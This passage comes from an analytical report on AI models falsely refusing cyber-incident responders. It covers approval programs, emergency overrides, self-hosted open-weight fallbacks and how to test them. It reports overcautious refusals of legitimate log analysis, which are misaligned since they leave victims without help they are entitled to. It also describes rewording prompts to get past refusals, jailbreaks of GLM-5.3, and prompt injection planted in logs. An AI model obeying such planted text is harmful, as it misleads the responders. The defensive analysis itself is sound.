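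A team in this position could narrow down the cause in a few minutes by opening a new conversation and resending an early request that had succeeded. If the model now refuses it repeatedly, the account or the provider's settings have probably changed, and rewording won't help. If the model answers, the cause is more likely the content of the later requests or the length of the old conversation, and the team can split its work into short conversations while it waits for approval.

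Verified access is also vulnerable to key theft. Anyone with a copy of a key can use it until the provider revokes it, and if the key gives its owner relaxed refusals, the thief gets them too. No report indicates that any key exposed in the OpenCode breach had relaxed refusals. Anthropic requires Defense Access keys to expire within seven days, but a thief could still use one for up to a week, several times as long as the attack on OpenCode had lasted when Raad described it. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow such keys in the program.

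### Approval time as downtime

A reliability engineer would count the wait for approval as time when the backup is out of service. Suppose a model falsely refuses 50% of a team's requests during an attack, as in the earlier two-state example, and verified access cuts this to 10%. If the team applies when the attack begins and sends its requests at a steady rate, the share refused over the whole attack is

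10% + 40% × (waiting time / length of the attack)

up to a maximum of 50%. With these invented rates, the results are:

| Wait for access | Requests refused in a 12-hour attack | Requests refused in a 4-day attack |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the team arranged it beforehand | 10% | 10% |
| 6 hours | 30% | 12.5% |
| 2 days | 50% | 30% |
| 10 days | 50% | 50% |

A two-day wait removes half of the benefit in the longer attack and all of it in the shorter one. This estimate is optimistic, because a team usually applies only after its first refusals, and administrators have to turn on access after approval.

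An attack may last only hours or days. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites sources who told Bloomberg that OpenAI's models carried out that intrusion within hours, though Hugging Face says they were inside its systems for two and a half days. Hugging Face was admitted to OpenAI's program only after the attack.

Anthropic has shortened its target time for processing applications. In early October the target was seven business days, so an application sent on Saturday, October 17, would have had a target date of Tuesday, October 27. The current target for Defense Access is two days. Some applicants have waited less. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. But that was in the program's first weeks, and one quick approval is weak evidence of how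 long the wait would be when many companies are under attack and apply together.

A rejection is worse than a slow approval. In August, OpenAI said that applicants who failed verification could not retry or appeal, and that its support staff could not override the result. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is too late for most attacks.

Access arranged in advance can also lapse. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user reports having had access since mid-April. The user's work email address did not qualify under new account-security rules, so OpenAI's support staff suggested opening a new account, but verification on that account failed. According to OpenAI, individuals had to meet the new rules, which require a physical security key, by October 1. A user who discovers this requirement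 during an attack may have to wait for a key to arrive in the mail.

Teams should therefore test their access regularly with a request that the ordinary safeguards block and the relaxed ones allow, because the model would answer a harmless question even if the access had lapsed.

### The next victim may not be on the list

An approval list helps only the organizations on it, and nobody knows which organization attackers will choose next. Security companies and large banks are likely to enroll. School districts and small clinics probably won't, because they have no security team to notice that the program exists. They may also gain the most from an AI model in a crisis, since they have few experts to do the work by hand.

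Approving the responders instead of the victims solves part of this problem. Many companies hire an outside firm after a breach, and there are far fewer such firms than potential victims. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner program that lets approved firms, including IBM, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, use the models in their customers' incidents. The access stays with the firm, and the safeguards can include logging, monitoring and a defined scope for the work. A clinic that has never heard of Daybreak can benefit from it by calling one of these firms.

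This works less well in a wave of attacks. If fifty clients call the same firm on one weekend, it won't have enough staff to help them all, however freely the models answer. Victims that can't afford such a firm gain nothing.

The providers' reason for not simply believing anyone who reports an emergency is that attackers would report emergencies too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing software or someone planning to exploit it. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the resulting principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards."

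Attackers already make such claims. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* summarizes an investigation that recovered more than 1,000 AI agent sessions from a server used in real break-ins. The attacker had made the tasks look like authorized security tests. Such claims might not help defenders much anyway, since models in the student competition refused more often when a prompt mentioned authorization.

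The providers are right that a typed claim is nearly worthless as evidence, because an attacker can make one effortlessly. That is a reason to check claims, but not a reason for the check to take days. A quick check is useful if genuine victims can pass it much more easily than attackers can.

In the earlier example, 95 defenders and five attackers send the same request. If the provider added a ten-minute check that 90% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers could pass, about 99.7% of those who passed would be defenders. Nine or ten defenders would still fail the check and have to use the slower route.

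### Breaking the glass in hospitals

Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records. Their software normally limits each doctor to certain patients' records, but a doctor may have to treat an unconscious patient whose record they have no permission to open. Many systems include an override called "break the glass", after the glass that covers a fire alarm. The doctor gives a reason and gets the record at once. The software logs the access, and someone can review it afterwards.

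US health privacy rules support both parts of this arrangement. Section 164.312 of the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals and other covered organizations to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health information in an emergency, and to record and examine activity in the systems that hold that information. The rule does not require break-the-glass software, and the emergency procedure may also have to cover events such as a power failure.

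An override can become routine. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, examined the logs of a hospital records system in Norway. In one month, staff had used exceptions to open the records of roughly half of the patients. They concluded that the exceptions were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. The size of the log and the uninformative reasons recorded in it made auditing for misuse infeasible.

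The likely cause was that the normal rules withheld records doctors and nurses regularly needed, so they used the override to do their jobs. An AI provider with a high rate of false refusals on ordinary days would have the same trouble. Suppose 100,000 security teams can use an override. If each team uses it once a month to get past a routine false refusal, the provider has about 3,300 cases a day to review. If only one team in a hundred uses it in a year, for a real incident, the provider has about three a day. Reviewing overrides afterward is therefore practical only if the provider has first reduced false refusals in routine work.

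The prospect of a review also deters misuse better in a hospital, which employs the doctor or at least knows who he is. He can lose his job for looking at a neighbor's file. An attacker who fools an AI provider may be anonymous and in another country, so a review doesn't deter him. If the provider closes his account, he still has the working exploit.

### An emergency override for AI services

An equivalent for AI would grant access within minutes, for a short time, and review each use later. Many of the pieces already exist. For example, Anthropic asks applicants who reach Claude through a cloud platform to run a command that proves they administer the cloud account. A provider could combine such pieces as follows:

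| Part | How it could work | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Registered identity | Every business customer names its responders and registers their physical security keys when it opens an account. | An attacker registers a shell company months ahead or steals a responder's key. |
| Proof of control | The responder runs a command in the affected cloud account or adds a record to the company's domain. | An intruder with administrator rights passes the test, and a victim who is locked out fails it. |
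| Time limit | The relaxed refusals end after 72 hours unless a member of the provider's staff renews them. | An attacker finishes within the window or uses several accounts in turn. |
| Logging | The provider keeps the requests and answers for review. | Someone steals the logs, which may contain the victim's passwords. |
| Later review | A person checks each use within a few days and ends access for misuse. | The harm is already done, or attackers file so many false reports that reviewers fall behind. |

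Registration in this scheme requires much less than approval in the current programs. The provider would confirm who a customer is, but ask about its security work only when the customer reported an incident. That would bring in many organizations that would never apply to a program for security professionals, including some of the schools and clinics, though not organizations without an account.

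Proof of control is the weakest part, because an intruder also takes control of the victim's systems. The agent that broke into Hugging Face had collected credentials for the company's internal clusters and might have passed a test based on one of them. The provider should also require something that an intruder on the network is unlikely to have, such as the registered physical key, and phone a second person at the company. If that person knows of no incident, the provider can close the window immediately.

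A longer time limit interrupts defenders less but gives an impostor more time. Attackers were still trying to get into OpenCode's systems after 48 hours, and the campaign against Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days, so both teams would have had to renew a 24-hour window. A 72-hour window would have covered OpenCode's first weekend, but it would also give an impostor three days. The provider can shorten that time by monitoring the session live and stopping it if the requests move from the victim's systems to someone else's.

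The scope of the override matters more than its duration. A doctor who breaks the glass gets one patient's record, not the whole hospital's. An AI override could likewise let a responder decode malware, rebuild a timeline and list stolen credentials, while the model would still refuse to write new exploits. An impostor would then get help only with analyzing material he already has. That would still help a thief who has a lot of stolen data, so the provider might also leave working passwords out of the answers and name only the accounts they belong to. This would be enough for most victims, since they need to know which passwords to change.

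The override also has to work when the victim's own sign-in system has failed or the intruder controls it. If responders normally log in to the AI service through their company's network, the attack could also disable the override. They would need a separate login that uses only the registered physical key, and they would have to practice using it before an attack.

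## A self-hosted model as the defender's fallback

Verified access still depends on the provider's approval, and sometimes on a login that the intruder may control. An open-weight model on the defender's own machines needs neither. After GLM-5.2 processed the log that the Claude models had refused, Hugging Face recommended keeping such a model ready. But a standby model takes work to maintain, and an intruder may disable it along with everything else on the network.

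### Hardware, staff and cost

A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes in a common format that uses one byte per parameter, or 500 in a more compressed format that uses half a byte, plus room for the text it is processing. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2,300 gigabytes. An anonymous reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure claimed that four Sparks, Nvidia's desktop AI computers, can run GLM-5.2. This is plausible for a compressed version, since four Sparks have 512 gigabytes in total, but they would process a long log slowly.

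Defenders can't set up a self-hosted model during an attack. Talos, Cisco's security research group, warns that buying the chips can take months and that few security teams employ anyone who can run a large model. SANS estimates that even arranging rented computing capacity takes weeks.

Running the model is cheap by comparison. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares runs of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). At the developers' advertised prices in mid-2026, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. If each of the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's log took 2,000 tokens and the agents read the log three times, using GLM-5.2 would have cost roughly $50.

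Most of the expense comes from keeping the machines available. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip per hour, running eight chips all the time costs about $350,000 a year. Renting them only for an eight-hour rehearsal each month and one four-day incident would cost about $7,700 a year, provided that chips are available to rent on the day of the attack.

SANS therefore advises small teams to get a provider's approval and sign the contract before an incident, rather than buy chips. They should then connect to the model through a thin layer of software that also works with other models. The model also needs tools for examining evidence, and SANS suggests Protocol SIFT, a free framework that connects AI agents to more than 200 incident-response tools but is still a proof of concept.

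### The gap on security work

AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best hosted models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

Later results are mixed. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, though it did worse than Western models on other security tests. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers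 say* (2026), that was Irregular's best result for an open model but behind the leading models. The leading models have also improved. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by December 1, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking range AISI has built.

These tests mostly measure skill at attacking, not the log analysis a responder mostly needs. GLM-5.2 analyzed the July log even though it was already months behind the best hosted models. A team choosing a fallback would learn more from testing each candidate on an old incident log with known answers than from any of these rankings.

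### Four ways to arrange it

Talos calls the time that defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty" and wants defenders to control the safeguards on their own models. Talos is part of a security vendor and so has an interest in how companies spend their security budgets, but it is frank about the drawbacks of the four options it describes.

| Option | Benefit | Drawback | How an emergency could defeat it |
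|---|---|---|---|
| Private hosting on the team's own chips or a dedicated private cloud | The team chooses the model and its rules. | High upfront cost, slow delivery, scarce specialists | The intruder reaches the servers. |
| Model-as-a-service, in which a company such as Baseten or Together AI runs the team's chosen model | No hardware to look after and no added refusals | Dedicated machines are often scarce, and shared ones can bring the guardrails back. | Many victims want machines at once. |
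| Hybrid fallback, in which a gateway sends refused requests to a smaller model that the team controls | The team keeps the best hosted model for daily work. | Two models to keep consistent | The gateway misses a refusal, or the small model overloads. |
| Collective inference, in which an industry group pays for one shared model | Members split the cost and set the rules. | Members have to agree on the rules. | Attackers hit several members together. |

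A self-hosted open-weight model keeps whatever refusals its developer trained into it, so Talos goes too far in promising that private hosting has no safety penalty and that the hybrid gives "a guaranteed response". AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly on reverse engineering, although a few retries got past the refusals. Llama 3.3 refused 6.6% of prompts in the student competition. Users can remove the refusal training, but they then have to test the changed model again.

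The hybrid looks like the best compromise, but its gateway has to recognize refusals, and searching for set phrases, as in the student competition study, makes many mistakes. The gateway also sends everything to the hosted provider first, which exposes the attack log and might get the account flagged. During an incident, responders should be able to bypass the hosted model and send all their work to the fallback.

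Collective inference is weakest against a campaign that targets a whole industry. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days of each other in late September and early October. If those institutions had shared a model sized for one victim at a time, some would have had to wait to use it.

### How security firms combine models

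Security vendors are adopting versions of the hybrid. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes the Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 vendors founded in July. (A SOC, or security operations center, is the team that watches a company's systems.) The alliance's proposed design keeps the security data and the rules for using it separate from the AI models, so a vendor can replace a model that refuses. Andrew Braunberg, an analyst at Omdia, adds that the replacement can also be a small specialist model or ordinary automation without AI.

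The threat-detection company ExtraHop tested this in its lab by asking AI agents to investigate attacks on a known Windows flaw. Many models refused when the request named the flaw and asked about signs of exploitation. Most models completed the task when the team instead described a server making connections it had no reason to make and gave step-by-step instructions. One major model refused every version.

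Rewording works when responders can describe the behavior they are looking for. It would have helped less at Hugging Face, where responders had to analyze the attacker's code itself. ExtraHop hasn't said how many models it tried or which ones refused the same wording, so its exercise shows that models differ in what they refuse, but not how much protection using several models would give.

Palo Alto Networks found that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities in its tests, and that the major models found surprisingly different ones. This is a good reason to use several models when looking for flaws, but models that miss different flaws may still refuse to analyze the same log.

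### Causes shared with the attack

Suppose the hosted model refuses half of a team's requests in an emergency, and the self-hosted fallback is not ready in 10% of incidents, perhaps because a software update broke it, but otherwise answers everything. If the refusals and the fallback's failures are independent, the team gets no answer to 50% × 10% = 5% of its requests.

Now suppose the attack also has a 20% chance of disabling the fallback. The fallback works only if it was ready and the attack didn't disable it, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. It is unavailable the other 28% of the time, and the share of requests without an answer rises to 14%.

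| Illustrative case | Fallback unavailable | Requests that neither model answers |
|---|---|---|
| The attack can't reach the fallback | 10% | 5% |
| The attack disables it 20% of the time | 28% | 14% |
| The same, after better upkeep cuts unreadiness to 2% | 21.6% | 10.8% |
| The same as the second row, after isolation cuts disabling to 2% | 11.8% | 5.9% |

With these numbers, separating the fallback from the network helps more than maintaining it better. The 14% is also an average across incidents. The team gets every answer in 72% of them and is missing half in the other 28%.

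The most obvious shared cause of failure is hosting the fallback on the systems under attack. The July intruder moved through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters, and a fallback model on one of those would have been unavailable or untrustworthy. Responders can also lock themselves out of a model that relies on the company's ordinary sign-in system when they cut network connections, revoke credentials or rebuild machines.

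A team that plans to download a model only when it needs one also depends on the download source. Hugging Face is a main source of open-weight models, so a team that wanted GLM-5.2 that week might have had to download it from a company in the middle of a break-in. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with its public models, but the team could not have known that during the attack. It would have needed to have its own copy already, with a checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) stored elsewhere.

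A standby model should therefore have its own machines, its own accounts and no route back into the company's network. Responders can carry copies of the logs to it. A rented model needs a separate account, with sign-in keys kept off the company's network.

Logs can carry an attack even when the model is isolated. A language model reads its instructions and its evidence as one stream of text, so an intruder can plant instructions in the evidence, a technique called prompt injection. The intruder might name a file "review finished, no credentials stolen" or hide a longer command in a script. The same planted text could mislead both the hosted model and the fallback. GLM-5.3 might be a risky fallback because Irregular found in separate tests that it repeatedly ignored instructions, and an analyst needs a model that stays on task.

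Responders can limit the damage by giving the model read-only copies of the logs, no working credentials and no internet access. They can also require it to cite a log line for every finding, which exposes invented findings but not omitted ones.

### Testing readiness

Talos advises teams to start by measuring how often their models refuse. A test of a fallback model should use logs from past attacks with the exploit code left in.

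If a model's true refusal rate is r, the chance that it answers 300 independent requests without refusing is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. At r = 1% that chance is just under 5%. A team that sees no refusals in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. One refusal in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Prompts from the same incident count for less, because a model that answers one will probably answer the next. A standard correction for this is

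effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of prompts, m is the number from each incident, and ρ is the correlation between results within an incident. With 300 prompts from ten incidents and a correlation of 0.2, the test is worth about 44 independent trials, and no refusals would show only that the rate is below about 7%. If every prompt from an incident always got the same result, there would be ten trials and the limit would be 26%. Thirty more incidents would improve the test far more than thirty more prompts from the same log.

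Teams can run hundreds of prompts in an afternoon, but each rehearsal of starting the fallback is only one trial, so checking its readiness takes much longer. Twelve successful monthly rehearsals show only that the model is unready less than 22% of the time. Showing that it is unready less than 10% of the time takes 29 successes in a row, or nearly seven months of weekly rehearsals. In each rehearsal, whoever is on call should start the model with the company's normal sign-in switched off, load a log and get a usable timeline.

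A team also needs to check the model's answers, because a model that never refuses but misses a third of the stolen passwords would leave the intruder a way back in. The team can plant 50 dummy passwords and a few hostile instructions in an old log, then count how many of the passwords the model lists and check whether it obeys any of the instructions.

Hidden behavior is harder to test for. SANS says that a fallback model is part of a company's security infrastructure and deserves the same scrutiny as the rest of it. According to SANS, Hugging Face's team acknowledged that it had not yet evaluated its own model this way. A partial check is to give the model two copies of a log that differ only in a detail that might trigger such behavior, such as the country the attacker's tools come from, and compare the findings.

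### The same models in attackers' hands

Attackers can download these models too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It said lower costs were largely due to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The House Homeland Security Committee says the attacker in the South Korean breaches reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

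GLM-5.3 has some safeguards, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. They describe its ability to build exploits as strong and similar to that of Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier.

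This is a serious argument against publishing the weights of very capable models. Nobody can recall them, as AISI points out, and their safeguards are often easy to remove. The argument is much weaker against a hospital keeping a copy of a model that anyone can already download, because that copy gives attackers nothing new. If reading logs takes less skill than breaking into networks, defenders can use an older open model as a fallback and don't need developers to publish the models that are best at hacking. GLM-5.2's work in July supports this, although it is one case.

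A self-hosted model also has no provider monitoring it for misuse. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) lists this lack of monitoring among the reasons open models appeal to attackers. Inside a company, a dishonest employee could use the standby model to plan a theft, or an intruder who gained access could misuse it. The owner has to add controls, such as keeping the machine switched off between rehearsals, requiring two people to start it, and copying every request to a log that its users can't edit.

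### The proposed limits on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published an investigation of American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They warned that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions, as it did with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

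The chairmen's concern about dependence applies more to a model in daily use than to one kept on standby. They note that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Neither would stop a stored copy from running, though a team should check that its license allows the use. If the surrounding software also works with other models, as SANS advises, the team can switch by testing another model, without rebuilding a product.

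Their warning that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss applies fully to a fallback. A model on an isolated machine can't send data to Beijing, but it could still give a misleading answer, which would be worst during an investigation of a Chinese state intrusion. This is undocumented, but the possibility is a good reason for organizations that Chinese state hackers are likely to attack to prefer another model, or to have a second model check the findings.

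A ban that covered GLM would be most damaging in the situations where refusals do the most harm. If a power company lost GLM as a fallback and had nothing as good to replace it, its responders would again have to ask a hosted provider for an exception, while the attackers would still have the model. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting isolated copies used only to analyze incidents, or by delaying the ban until they have tested a replacement on that work.

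The existing federal limits are narrower. The House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) describes an October order that bans DeepSeek technology from the systems of federal civilian agencies. The order doesn't cover private companies, but it shows how a government could remove a fallback, and a wave of attacks using Chinese models could prompt a wider ban.

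### American and European alternatives

The House investigation found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete at the price and performance customers want. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

Amazon released an American candidate, Ergo, on December 1, eleven days after the chairmen's findings, so the investigation did not assess it. The proposed ban would still allow a federal contractor to run Ergo.

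The Paris company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October. A ban on Chinese models would not cover it. A European hospital might also prefer it to an American model, for the same reason that Americans worry about Chinese models.

Either model's value as a fallback depends on whether it will read an attack log, and how well. A Western developer might train an open model on refusal examples like those used for its hosted competitors, and the model could then refuse the same requests. Both models need the 300-prompt test before anyone relies on them.

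A team can store two models on one server and load either, so the second requires more disk space but no extra chips. A company could keep GLM for most incidents and Ergo for work where its contracts forbid Chinese models. The second model protects against a refusal, a hidden flaw or a ban, but not against the loss of the server.

### Working without AI

The last fallback is for analysts to review the log themselves, which avoids refusals. This looked impractical in July, because at 200 actions a day, one analyst would have needed 88 working days to review Hugging Face's log, and a team of eight would have needed 11. Ordinary software can shorten this. Most of the actions had failed, and if a script could safely discard nine in ten actions, the same team would need about a day for the rest. But the script might discard something important, just as a plain search of those logs missed most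 of the secrets.

Defenders can also act before they understand what happened. They can replace every credential instead of working out which ones the intruder touched, and rebuild machines from clean copies instead of inspecting each one. SANS notes that against an automated attacker, rebuilding sometimes has to replace investigation. Replacing and rebuilding everything causes more disruption than a targeted repair, and it doesn't show what data the intruder took, which a company may have to tell its customers. But it can cut off the intruder's access while the investigation continues more slowly.

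Some preparations help whether or not a model is available. SANS recommends planting decoy credentials that raise an alarm when someone uses them, and Hugging Face's team said it should have had some in place. An AI agent that tries every password it finds is likely to trip one early, and the alarm shows responders where it has been without anyone reading the log. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks were new. Organizations that had fixed them would have had fewer logs to analyze.
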